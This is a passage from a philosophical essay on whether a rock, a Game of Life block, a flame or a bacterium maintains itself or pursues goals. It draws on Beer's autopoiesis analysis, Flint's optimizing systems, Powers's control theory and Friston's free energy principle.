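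The biologist Ervin Bauer had already proposed a physical law of this kind in *Theoretical Biology*, published in Russian in 1935. He held that only living systems are never in equilibrium, and that they continually use their free energy to work against the equilibrium their surroundings would otherwise bring about. For active cells, this agrees well with modern biochemistry. Bauer also thought that the molecules of living matter were out of equilibrium, which isn't true in general. The pig enzyme in the chaperone experiments, for instance, was stable at 25 °C without a supply of energy.

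Grandpierre, in *The Fundamental Principles of Existence and the Origin of Physical Laws*, imagines someone throwing a stone and a living bird into the air. The stone falls and the bird flies away. He infers that something other than physical forces must direct the bird. But the bird has chemical energy, muscles and a nervous system, and it can use them without violating physical laws. The argument that rocks don't maintain themselves doesn't require a special life force.

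The philosopher Nicholson applies the contrast to machines. A machine exists independently of what it does, whereas an organism's activities are ultimately directed at maintaining its own organisation. Like the granite, a parked car continues to exist without doing anything.

### The block in the Game of Life

Arguments about rocks and flames involve complicated physics, but the rules of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life are simple enough for anyone to check what a pattern does. The game uses a grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. According to *Conway's “Game of Life” and the Epigenetic Principle*, a live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours.

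Four live cells in a two-by-two square form a *block*. Each has the other three as neighbours, so all four survive. Of the twelve dead cells around them, eight share an edge with the block and have two live neighbours, while the four at the corners have one. None has three, so no new cells appear, and an undisturbed block never changes.

If you remove one cell from the block, the other three still have two live neighbours each and survive. The empty square has three live neighbours, so a cell is born there and the block is restored. If you remove any two cells, each survivor has only one live neighbour, and both die. Adding a cell has different effects.

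| Change to an isolated block | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove one live cell | The block returns after one step |
| Remove any two live cells | The grid is empty after one step |
| Add a live cell that shares an edge with the block | The grid is empty after four steps |
| Add a live cell that touches the block only at a corner | After one step, a different stable pattern of five cells replaces the block |

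The block recovers after losing one of its four live cells, but one extra live cell in the wrong place destroys it. A ball in a valley can also have a lopsided basin of attraction, but the block's basin doesn't depend on energy, which the rules don't include.

Only someone outside the game can remove a single cell. While the twelve surrounding cells are dead, the rules guarantee that all four live cells survive. Another pattern can harm the block only by first bringing one of the surrounding cells to life. One live cell is enough to do this. If it is level with a side of the block, with one empty square between them, the block becomes a six-cell pattern known as a beehive after two steps.

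The twenty cells just outside the dead border can be filled in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Only 15,125 of these, about one in 69, leave the block and its border unchanged after one step. So the block can last for ever on an empty grid but rarely survives when the cells around it are filled at random. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed a large number of Game of Life patterns and found that few could recover.

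### Beer's analysis

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its processes produce the components that carry on those same processes and set the system apart from its surroundings. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer made this theory of living organisation precise by examining the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, as a simple model of such a system.

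In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul treat each update of a cell as a process and sort the processes by result. *Production* turns a dead cell live, *destruction* turns a live cell dead, and *maintenance* leaves a cell as it was, whether live or dead. One process depends on another if it uses the state that the other produced a step earlier. For a glider in all the surroundings it can survive, these dependencies form a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Apart from 32 processes for cells that the glider leaves behind, the network is closed, meaning that its processes support one another.

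The network also determines when the glider will cease to exist. Beer and colleagues counted every arrangement of a glider and the cells that could affect its next two steps. Of the arrangements that contain a glider, only about one in 790 still has one after a single step. The limits on what the glider can survive follow from its organisation and the rules of the game, whereas a modeller might declare a model cell dead once some chemical falls below a chosen level.

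Gaul, in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, applies the method to the block. He counts the dead border as part of the block because its cells can affect the live ones at the next step, so a two-by-two block has sixteen cells. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, draws the resulting network. The four live cells undergo maintenance, and what happens to the twelve border cells depends partly on what lies outside. On an empty grid, the border cells undergo maintenance too, so all sixteen processes leave their cells unchanged. The processes still form a closed network, since each cell's next state depends on its neighbours.

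By Gaul's method, the block has the same general form of organisation as the glider. But Maturana and Varela's definition requires processes of production, and no cell in an undisturbed block goes from dead to live. Barry McMullin, writing in The Observer (1993), an early electronic newsletter, called the block "a completely static pattern on a fixed set of cells". A glider continually gains and loses live cells, so the claim that it produces itself is much easier to defend. Calling what happens to the block's unchanged cells "maintenance" doesn't settle whether the block maintains itself, because Beer's term covers any update that leaves a cell as it was, even in an empty region of the grid.

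What counts as recovery also depends on a choice by the observer. Gaul describes a larger six-by-six block, under different rules, that can have two extra live cells in its border and lose them one step later. An observer can say that the block persisted in a slightly altered form, or that it disappeared briefly and came back. Gaul points out that the number of steps allowed for recovery is partly arbitrary.

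### Does activity depend on the description?

Conway presented the Game of Life as a game played with counters on a board. A player can leave the four counters of a block untouched at every turn, whereas a computer program may calculate a new grid at each step and write the four live cells into memory again. The same pattern, under the same rules, can therefore be left alone in one version of the game and rewritten at every step in another.

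The rules of the Game of Life don't settle whether the block maintains itself. A cell with three live neighbours will be live at the next step whatever its present state. We call this survival if the cell is live now and birth if it is dead. Each cell of the block has exactly three live neighbours, so one could say that the other three re-create it at every step, but one could equally say that nothing happens. Both descriptions give the same predictions, including the return of a missing cell.

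Descriptions can also differ in scale. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, a work on the foundations of statistical mechanics, illustrates this with the Game of Life, which can be described in terms of its cells or the patterns they form. A pattern called a glider moves across the grid, although no cell moves. Likewise, a rock looks still while its atoms vibrate.

Strict self-maintenance requires activity that consumes usable energy, and the vibration of a rock's atoms at equilibrium consumes none. Whether the rock is active would be just a matter of how closely one looks only if any motion counted as activity. A coarse description can omit dissipation, but a system truly at equilibrium has none for a finer description to include. The Game of Life has no energy of its own, so whether a block in it consumes energy can be answered only for a particular board or computer. In a computer,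 the power supply provides the energy for the updates, and the block does nothing to secure that supply.

### How much must a system do for itself?

A system can maintain itself without producing everything it needs. A flame doesn't make its oxygen or wax, and a bacterium doesn't make the sugar it swims towards. If the requirement is only that the parts help to keep one another in place, the rock and the block meet it too, because each atom contributes to the forces that hold its neighbours. The rock fails the strict definition because its parts hold one another in place without consuming energy, and the heated pan of water fails because the stove keeps it away from equilibrium.

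Even this depends on where one draws the boundary. A pan of water, a burner and a full gas bottle could together count as one system that sustains its own convection until the gas runs out. But the convection contributes nothing to the heat supply that keeps it going, because turning the water's circulation into heat would take another device. A candle flame, by contrast, helps to vaporise the wax it will burn next. One can require this kind of feedback wherever one draws the boundary.

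Ashby's strict view of "self" makes it hard to use his work to argue that the granite maintains itself. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a web page on his work, notes that his 1962 paper claims there is really no such thing as self-organisation. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a system from one state to the next, and he argued that a system can't change its own rule. If the rule seems to change, some other variable must be changing it, and including that variable gives a larger system with a fixed rule. By this standard, even the bacterium that switches from swimming to tumbling follows one rule that covers both. Ashby's theory can therefore describe organisms as stable, but it gives no special meaning to the claim that they keep *themselves* stable.

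### Is the dispute only about a word?

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in "Verbal Disputes" (2011) that we can test whether a dispute is merely about words by forbidding the disputed term and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything.

Much of the dispute over whether a rock "maintains itself" is about the word "maintain". Without using it, both sides can agree that the rock's atoms return to their positions after small displacements, that it needs no supply of energy, and that a large enough blow will break it. Anyone who wants to say that a rock maintains itself can do so, as long as they don't then rely on the strict sense of the word in an argument.

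Two disagreements remain. One is about Spinoza's claim that every individual thing strives to persist and that this striving is its essence, which is more than a dispute about words. The other is about Bickhard's claim that functions and norms arise from the need for continuing support. On his view, things can go well or badly for a bacterium, and in a very thin sense for a flame, but not for a rock. If he is wrong, the flame and the rock still differ physically, but that difference doesn't make anything good or bad for either of them.

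A definition of agency that avoids the word "maintain" has to state what it requires. Possible criteria are how large a disturbance a configuration survives, whether it needs a supply of energy, whether the system's own processes help to secure what it needs, and whether it can do something else when conditions change. A definition that requires only recovery from small disturbances includes the granite. Requiring an energy supply as well excludes the granite but includes the heated pan. If the system must also help to secure its own conditions, the definition excludes the pan but still includes the flame. Adding the ability to switch to a different activity leaves only the bacterium.

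## Is returning to a minimum the same as pursuing a goal?

A ball released anywhere on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom. A dog moved a short distance in its sleep still finds its water bowl when it wakes. Each reaches the same end from different starting points. Several theories of goals start from this resemblance because it can be described without mentioning minds. If reaching the same end from different starting points were enough to have a goal, anything that returns to an energy minimum would have one.

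### Flint's optimizing systems

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint developed this idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from anywhere in its basin of attraction into a smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it starts correcting the new number and still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. Another example is a team building a house in a sealed chamber stocked with food and materials. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

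Flint treats the builders and bricks as one system and describes three ways such systems differ. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance, and how severe, the system can undergo and still end up in the same place. *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides this way, but a tree does not, because no single part of it grows the rest. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no change that small will make a ball settle halfway up the side of a valley.

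His verdicts on particular cases follow from comparing where a system can start with where it ends up.

| System | Where it can start | Where it ends up | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Anywhere in the valley | The lowest point | Yes |
| Tree in fertile ground | A seed or a tree of any size | A fully grown tree | Yes |
| Rock on a beach | Molecules bound together as a rock | The same set | No |
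| Water in a capped bottle | All the water inside | The same set | No |
| Satellite | Any orbit | Whichever orbit the last push left it in | No |
| Moving billiard balls | Any arrangement | An arrangement that changes with every disturbance | No |

The bottle example comes from Daniel Filan, who pointed out that some definitions of optimization would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules from spreading much more widely. Flint answers that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin and the target set are the same. A molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. He says the same of the rock, which remains in one piece but does not move from a wide range of configurations into a narrow one.

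Flint says a satellite is not an optimizing system because a push permanently changes its orbit. Later in the essay, though, he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, which would make it an optimizing system. His earlier verdict is better, because nearby paths converge on a stable limit cycle but not on an orbit without drag. The ball qualifies only because it loses energy as heat through friction. Without friction, any push would permanently change the size of its swing.

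### What the rock scores

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree but gives no formula in the essay. A simple one that fits his definition, though it is not his, is

degree in bits = log₂(size of basin ÷ size of target set)

If a ball can start in any of 1,024 distinguishable positions and always ends in the same one, the degree is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. For the rock and the bottle, the two sets are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the degree is 0.

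The rock's value of zero depends on how we describe its configuration. Squeezing a rock slightly makes no difference if the description is "molecules bound together", but it does change the rock's length. A press can shorten a ten-centimetre bar of granite by a tenth of a millimetre without breaking it, and the bar springs back when the press opens. If we describe the bar by its length, measured to the nearest ten-thousandth of a millimetre, about 1,000 starting lengths lead to one final length, which gives roughly 10 bits, the same as the ball. Similarly, in the Game of Life, five of the sixteen possible patterns in a two-by-two square end up as the complete block on an otherwise empty grid, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits.

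Under Flint's definition, therefore, the rock qualifies because it returns to a minimum, not because it persists. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude rocks.

The score also depends on the level of description, because the target set is smaller than the basin only if the description omits the detailed motion of the atoms in the ground and the air. Flint asks for a physically closed system. In an isolated system that follows classical mechanics, by Liouville's theorem, a set of states keeps the same volume as it evolves, where a state includes the position and momentum of every atom. The states in which the ball is somewhere on the slope therefore can't all evolve into a smaller set. Instead, the ball's position becomes more predictable while the motion of the atoms in the ground and the air becomes less so. Making the position 10 bits more predictable must release at least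 10 × *kT* ln 2 of heat, about 0.18 eV at 300 K. A 100-gram ball that descends one metre releases about 6 × 10¹⁸ eV, so this lower limit hardly matters in practice.

One might object that a ball's descent should not count towards its score, because balls always roll down. *Draft*, an unfinished online post subtitled "The optimization toolbox", proposes to subtract a system's default behaviour by averaging the improvement over many starting points and counting only the excess over that average. Suppose the ball's 1,024 positions are ranked by their distance from the bottom. A ball that starts at the most distant position gains 10 bits on its way down, but the average start gains about 8.6, so the excess is only 1.4. Over all starts, the excess averages zero. The ball therefore scores nothing on average, but so would a person who always gets home from anywhere in town, if the default includes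 the person's own efforts. A reader of the post proposed a different reason for excluding the bottle cap, which is that it no longer keeps the water in if its surroundings change.

### A rock in a box and a black hole

Some goals have no target set. One reader gave Flint the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and will always try to go faster, whatever their current speed. To cover such cases, one could use a utility function to assign every state a number and ask whether the system moves towards higher numbers. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, because one can always invent a utility function that fits whatever happens.

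The reader replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens to the rock, and if someone moves it out of the box, nothing happens in response. Flint agreed that a constant utility function, which gives every state the same number, would describe this system. He compared it to a target set that contains every configuration, and said the degree of optimization should be zero in both cases. He then raised a harder example, a utility function that increases with entropy, which every isolated physical system would seem to pursue. Flint thought such a function should count for very little, since almost all configurations have high entropy and would receive nearly the same number, but he didn't know of a suitable measure.

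Another reader noticed that the same trick works with target sets. If a system flies off in a new direction whenever someone pushes it, one can add every place it might land to the target set. To prevent this, the set has to be small, and the reader suggested that a utility function should likewise have to be simple. Flint disagreed about simplicity, because the constant function is the simplest of all. He thought a utility function should have peaks that the system reaches from a wide range of starting points.

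The most awkward case for Flint's definition was a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy. If it gradually swallows the galaxy, the system moves from many configurations towards a few. Flint accepted that this would count as an optimizing system, as would a large planet that pulls in several smaller ones. But he said a black hole doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles in its path, and conceded that his definition wasn't yet a very good definition of agency.

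Flint's *The ground of optimization* partly answers this question with the example of a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball rolling on its own stops there, but the robot lifts the ball over. The essay treats this as a difference of degree, because the system with the robot tolerates more kinds of disturbance. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. For example, flipping the sign in one calculation could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead.

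A review published with the essay objects that agency needs learning as well as optimization. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer any world in a class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer also considers the phrase "despite perturbations" redundant, since a push that leaves a system inside its basin just gives it a new starting point. That is mathematically correct if the configuration includes everything that might change. But the valley with a barrier then becomes another starting point, and the robot and the ball differ in whether their basins include it.

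### The marble in the bowl

Philosophers had argued over a very similar case, usually a marble in a bowl, for decades before Flint. Much of that argument goes back to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive if the energy comes directly from the input, as when someone throws a stone. They looked for purpose only within active behaviour, and used "teleological" for purposeful behaviour guided by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's course.

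On this scheme, the marble's return is passive because whoever pushed it up the side supplied the energy, so the question of purpose doesn't arise. But Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the air supplies the energy. A soaring bird may be looking for food and steering with great skill, so knowing where a movement's energy comes from isn't enough by itself to tell whether the movement has a goal.

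The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for the difference in how a system's variables depend on one another. He took goal-directed behaviour to be persistent, meaning that it continues towards its end despite interference, and plastic, meaning that it can reach that end from different starting points. (Persistence in Nagel's sense is closer to what earlier sections called return.) A marble in a bowl seems to have both features. In lectures published in 1977, Nagel added that the variables that bring about the goal must be independent, so that at a given moment any value of one is physically compatible with any value of the other. In his example, the water content of blood, the kidneys can remove water and other tissues can release it, and no general law ties the two rates together. The force that restores the marble, however, depends directly on its displacement, so the two can't vary independently.

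This requirement is hard to apply consistently. In a healthy body, the activity of the kidneys depends on the state of the blood, so Nagel has to say that this dependence comes from the way the body is organised and not from a law of nature. But the force on the marble depends on its position only because of the bowl's shape, and in a shallower bowl the same displacement would produce a smaller force. If the bowl's shape counts as organisation, the marble's variables are as independent as the kidneys'.

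Andrew Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that a goal requires an internal state that represents the end, either a desire or something analogous to one. This excludes the marble, since nothing in it represents the bottom of the bowl, but it makes the bacterium a doubtful case. A swimming bacterium in effect compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago, which doesn't require it to represent where it will end up.

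Mark Bedau argued in "Goal-Directed Systems and the Good" (1992) that accounts like Nagel's leave out value. He held that whether a system is goal-directed depends partly on whether its behaviour brings about something good. Food is good for the bacterium, but resting at the bottom of a bowl isn't good for the marble. This matches most people's judgement of the two cases. But Bedau's proposal needs an account of why things can be good for a bacterium and not for a marble. The most developed account in the discussion so far is Bickhard's, which rests on the need for maintenance. If that account is right, goals depend on self-maintenance and can't be used to define agency independently of it.

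### Springs, motors and people

Control theory, the engineering of devices such as thermostats, offers another way to separate the marble from the bacterium. William Powers applied it to psychology and argued that organisms act to keep what they perceive in the state they prefer. Powers (1994), in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*, contrasts equilibrium with control by describing two children on a seesaw. At equilibrium, the heavier child's end rests on the ground and the forces balance. Control begins when someone pushes down on the lighter child's end until the board is level, and holds it there. If the children weigh 40 and 25 kilograms and sit equally far from the pivot, this takes a steady push of about 147 newtons. The person pushes harder when the board tips towards the heavier child and eases off when it tips the other way.

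Powers considers it important that the energy for the push comes from the person's meals and not from the seesaw. The seesaw affects the person only through light reflected into the eye, which carries very little energy and exerts no measurable force. The person can also decide to hold the board at a different angle. In the theory, this decision changes a reference signal, an internal value that the nervous system compares with the perceived angle. The board is then far from the equilibrium it would reach by itself, although all the forces balance again if we count the person as part of the system.

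Powers thought that purely mechanical substitutes, such as a weight that the tilting board pulls from one end towards the other, would fail because no device can give out more energy than it takes in. But stiff springs under the two ends would hold the board nearly level without an energy supply.

A spring and a powered controller can behave identically. Suppose a spring pushes a block back towards its resting place with a force of 1,000 newtons for each metre of displacement. A second block has a sensor and a battery-powered motor programmed to push it back with the same force. A steady push of 10 newtons moves either block by 0.01 metres, and each returns when the push ends, if there is enough friction to stop it oscillating. A record of pushes and positions would not show which block had the motor.

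The spring and the motor differ in the same way as granite and a flame. The spring returns its block with the 0.05 joules that the push stored in it, while the motor's circuit draws on its battery. The cut-off test applies here to the block's return instead of a flame's persistence. If someone disconnects the battery during the push, the motor's block slides away, but the spring has no supply to disconnect.

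*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) gives a general way to calculate a system's resistance to disturbance from its loop gain, which is the effect of the system's input on its output multiplied by the effect of that output on the input. The loop gain is negative if the output opposes changes in the input. At a loop gain of −30, the system cancels all but 1/31 (about 3%) of a disturbance's effect.

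Passive springs fit the same equation. A block on a soft spring of 100 newtons per metre moves 10 centimetres under a force of 10 newtons. Adding 3,000 newtons per metre of stiffness reduces the movement to 3.2 millimetres, 1/31 of the original distance. The result is the same whether the extra stiffness comes from a second spring or a motor, so loop gain measures how strongly something resists disturbance but doesn't show whether a controller is involved.

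Powers's 1994 definition of control requires more than resistance. Under this definition, a system controls a variable if it acts to keep that variable in an arbitrary state despite unpredictable influences of comparable size. In his experiments, a subject used a stick to move a short bar up and down on a screen, while a computer added a random disturbance that the subject couldn't see directly. Practised subjects kept the bar level with a mark to within about 2% of the full range, and their hand movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. They did equally well when Powers asked them to hold the bar at another position of their choice.

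A force that matches and opposes each disturbance is weak evidence of control on its own, because friction on a boulder produces one too. If you push a boulder with 10 newtons, friction pushes back with 10. If you push with 20, friction pushes back with 20, and the boulder stays put. If you roll the boulder to a new place, it will resist small pushes there just as well.

In another of Powers's experiments, subjects saw four bars, each with its own disturbance and all connected to the same stick, and chose one to hold steady. They could no longer control that bar when a strip of card covered it, but covering the others had no effect. Powers concluded that anyone who claims to have found a controlled variable must check that the system needs to sense that variable to control it. This check can't be performed on the boulder, because friction involves no separate sensor to block. The motor-driven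 block would pass, because disconnecting its sensor stops it from responding to displacement even when its battery is full.

Some controllers are also easier to recognise than the motor in the example. Powers's data suggested that his subjects kept adjusting the stick as long as any error remained. A motor that worked this way would bring its block back to the starting point while the 10-newton push continued. An ordinary spring can't do that, because it pushes back only while it is stretched or compressed.

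Whether a system meets the requirement of having its own energy supply depends on where its boundary is drawn. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken draws the boundary of an organism's control system around its nervous system, which leaves the muscles in the environment. Powers says that muscles provide by far the greatest amplification, so with Marken's boundary, most of the energy that holds up the seesaw comes from outside the control system. Even with this boundary, the control system still meets the requirements that it sense the variable and have an internal reference.

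In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (2013), the neuroscientist Henry Yin uses control to explain why a pigeon released into the air doesn't fall like a rock of the same mass. He considers control the chief difference between the behaviour of living and non-living things. His explanation of the bird is better than Grandpierre's, since negative feedback breaks no physical law. But Yin also calls the thermostat a teleological machine, so he needs another way to distinguish it from a pigeon. He points to the reference signal, which a user sets for the thermostat but which arises inside the organism. He also criticises Rosenblueth and Wiener for bringing the vocabulary of control theory into psychology without correctly explaining how it applies to behaviour.

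Powers's reference signal is close to what Flint calls retargetability. In both cases, a small internal change gives the system a new target without disabling it. You can also move a spring's resting point, but you have to move its anchor the same distance. A tiny signal is enough to change the motor's reference, and the battery then supplies the energy for the movement.

### McShea's fields

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea accept that even a falling rock has a goal in a minimal sense. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they follow Nagel in treating persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directed behaviour. They explain both by a larger *field* that surrounds and guides a thing, as gravity guides a rock down a well. The biologist Ernst Mayr called such processes "teleomatic", meaning that they reach an end simply by following natural laws.

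A dung beetle moving its ball away from a dung pile also relies on a field, the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters used shields to block beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. The beetle needs its eyes, nerves and legs, but these don't contain the information about which way to go.

For Babcock and McShea, agency is guidance that comes mainly from inside the system, so having a goal is not enough. They compare a swimmer carried away from shore by a rip current with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. The second swimmer's guidance is mainly internal, perhaps a large pattern of brain activity that corresponds to wanting quiet. In their view, agency tends to increase with the number of nested levels inside the system. A bacterium has some agency because it controls its flagellum. The rock has no significant internal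 levels, so they call it "negligibly agential".

Babcock and McShea's theory has some surprising consequences. A bacterium in water without a food gradient will eventually starve, but it has more agency than one following a gradient because nothing outside is guiding it. Babcock and McShea welcome this result and compare agency to other biological properties that are most useful in moderation. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, because the large rotating mass of air directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

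The hurricane makes the rock harder to dismiss. In a piece of granite, the crystal around each atom is much larger than the atom and guides it back after a small displacement, all inside the rock. Babcock and McShea could reply that this is only one shallow level of guidance and that agency comes in degrees, so the rock's agency may be "negligible". But they have no measure of how much less agency the rock has than the hurricane. They also borrow a broad notion of control from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. By that definition a valley controls a ball that rolls through it, though it controls nothing in Powers's sense.

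### Watson and the deeper hollow

Richard Watson, who studies the connections between evolution and learning, relates agency to energy minimisation more directly. In "Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems" (2024), he associates goal-directed behaviour with delayed gratification, in which a system accepts a worse state before reaching a better one. A ball at rest in a hollow can't climb over a ridge by itself, even if there is a deeper hollow on the other side.

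Watson is interested in systems with many interacting parts, where the best short-term state for each part may prevent a better arrangement of the whole. Two parts are enough to show this. Suppose each can be in state + or state −. Their energy is 3 units lower when they are in the same state, and 1 unit lower for each part in state +.

| States of the two parts | Original energy | Energy after learning |
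|---|---|---|
| Both − | −3 | −3 |
| One +, one − | −1 | −4 |
| Both + | −5 | −11 |

With the original energies, two parts that start in state − are stuck there. The energy would be lower if both were in state +, but switching either one first raises it from −3 to −1.

Learning can remove the obstacle. In 2011, Watson, Christopher Buckley and Rob Mills simulated networks that repeatedly settled from random starting states. Each time a network settled, its connections changed slightly to reinforce the arrangement it had reached. Over many rounds, the networks got better at finding arrangements with low energy by the original measure. The last column of the table imitates this effect by giving each part an extra preference of 3 units for state +, as if from past visits to the best arrangement. The first switch now lowers the modified energy from −3 to −4, although it still raises the original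 energy.

So Watson treats agency as compatible with energy minimisation. After learning, his network still moves downhill, but experience has changed the energy landscape, and measured on the original landscape the network now climbs out of poor minima. In the 2024 essay, he argues that this ability can belong to the system as a whole, and not just to its parts or its designer, if it comes from how experience has changed the relationships among the parts. Like Flint's reviewer, he makes learning important to agency, but he explains learning in terms of the same energy landscapes that describe the ball.

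The emphasis on learning matters because climbing out of a minimum is not enough to show that something pursues a goal. Random thermal kicks carry hot diamond over the ridge towards graphite, but no one would say the diamond is pursuing a goal. The kicks don't change the height of the ridge, whereas Watson's network changes its own landscape. Even so, requiring this kind of learning doesn't exclude every lifeless solid. Some disordered materials, when repeatedly sheared back and forth, settle into an arrangement that retains a trace of how far they were sheared. In simulations, gentle shearing can also bring a glass to a lower energy. The person or machine doing the shearing supplies the energy for each climb, but the random restarts in Watson's simulations also come from outside the network.

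## Does the free energy principle count a rock as an agent?

Karl Friston's free energy principle applies the same mathematics to anything that keeps to a limited range of states, from a bacterium to a brain. Under the principle, such a thing behaves as if it were drawing conclusions about its surroundings and acting on them. A rock keeps to a very limited range of states, so it seems to qualify as an agent too. Friston and his colleagues avoid this result by adding conditions, but it is debatable whether a real rock fails them.

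### Markov blankets and surprisal

Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, distinguishes a thing from everything else statistically. A thing has internal states, and a *Markov blanket* of further states separates them from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by also learning the internal states.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for working with networks of probabilities. The philosopher Kathryn Nave illustrates them with her partner's mood in her Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022). In her example, scoring goals in a video game affects his mood only by making him more likely to win. Once she knows whether he won, also knowing how many goals he scored doesn't help her predict his mood. The result is therefore part of the blanket around his mood,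 and the goals are outside it.

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, for example, the sensory states could be those of the membrane, and the active states could be those of the protein filaments just beneath it.

The *surprisal* of a state *x* is −ln *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of finding the system in that state. A state with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. The word doesn't imply that anyone feels surprised. A system is in a steady state when these probabilities stay constant. It may still enter states with high surprisal, but on average it then moves back towards states with lower surprisal.

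The free energy principle concerns *variational* free energy, not the thermodynamic free energy of earlier sections. Thermodynamic free energy has units of joules, whereas variational free energy is a pure number calculated from probabilities. They share a name because both have the form of an average energy minus an entropy term, although the "energy" in the variational version is a surprisal.

Variational free energy is never less than the surprisal of what the system senses. The gap between them measures how far the probabilities corresponding to the system's internal states are from the correct ones. Suppose the surroundings are warm 75% of the time, and a sensor is right 80% of the time, whether they are warm or cold. It reads "cold" 35% of the time, so that reading has a surprisal of 1.05. After a "cold" reading, the correct probability that the surroundings are warm is 43%. If the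 internal state still corresponds to 75%, the variational free energy is 1.26, and it falls to 1.05 once the internal state corresponds to 43%. Lowering it further requires a different reading. Moving somewhere warmer would make a "warm" reading likely, and the surprisal of that reading is 0.43. Friston's term *active inference* covers both the internal adjustment and the action.

### A grain in an energy well

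The principle describes a system's motion as a regular flow plus random fluctuations. If the system has a steady state, one can write the flow as

*f* = (*Q* − Γ) ∇(surprisal)

where ∇ gives the direction and steepness of the fastest increase in surprisal. (This short form assumes that *Q* and Γ are the same in every state.) Γ measures the strength of the random fluctuations. The Γ part of the flow moves the system towards more probable states and so offsets the fluctuations, which would otherwise spread it over an ever wider range. The *Q* part moves it between equally probable states, like a walker who circles a hill without going up or down.

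On a straight line there is no way to circle, so *Q* is zero. If the system's positions follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution around zero, the surprisal is *x*²/(2 × variance) plus a constant. Its slope is *x*/variance, which gives

*f* = −Γ*x*/variance

A tiny grain in water follows this equation if a spring-like force holds it in an energy well. Γ is then *kT* divided by the drag coefficient, and the variance is *kT* divided by the spring's stiffness. The *kT* cancels, so the flow is the spring's force divided by the drag coefficient. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across at 300 kelvin, with a stiffness of a millionth of a newton per metre, the typical distance from the centre is 64 nanometres. A displacement mostly dies away within about 8 milliseconds.

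For this grain, surprisal is energy divided by *kT*, plus a constant. "The grain tends to avoid surprising states" therefore means that it is rarely far up the side of its well. The grain fits the principle's equation exactly, with *Q* = 0 and no energy supply.

It is tempting to treat *Q* = 0 as the mark of thermodynamic equilibrium, but this requires several assumptions:

- The description includes every relevant variable. Otherwise a hidden pump could be doing the upkeep, as in the pumped pair of states described earlier.
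- The variables are ones like position, which keep their values when one plays a film backwards. Velocities change sign.
- The fluctuations have no memory and affect every variable.
- The friction and fluctuations come from surroundings at a single temperature.

A weight bouncing on a spring in still air shows why the choice of variables matters. At equilibrium, collisions with air molecules keep it moving very slightly. On a graph of position against velocity, this motion traces loops, so *Q* isn't zero even though the weight uses no energy supply.

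Circulation doesn't show that a system maintains itself, either. If someone stirs the water so that the grain also circles in its well, *Q* is no longer zero, but the distribution of positions can stay the same, as the occupancies did in the fuel-driven ring. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) calls the Γ part of the flow "dissipative" and the *Q* part "conservative". In the physical sense used so far, however, only the stirred grain dissipates energy at its steady state.

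Friston has suggested that circulation could separate organisms from stones. Nave quotes a 2013 paper in which he contrasted organisms with "a petrified stone" and wrote that the *Q* part, which describes circulation, "may hold the key for characterizing life forms". She objects that planetary orbits and the water cycle involve circulation too. She points out that minimising surprisal requires only the Γ part, so a system can satisfy the principle without any circulation.

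### Inert, active and strange particles

Friston and colleagues address agency by distinguishing several kinds of "particle", their word for anything with internal states and a Markov blanket.

| Kind of particle | What defines it | What an observer can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states | Nobody can observe whether its internal states infer anything |
| Active | It has active states | Any inference could show in its effects on the outside |
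| Conservative | It is active, and its random fluctuations are negligible | It looks as if it seeks preferred sensations and information |
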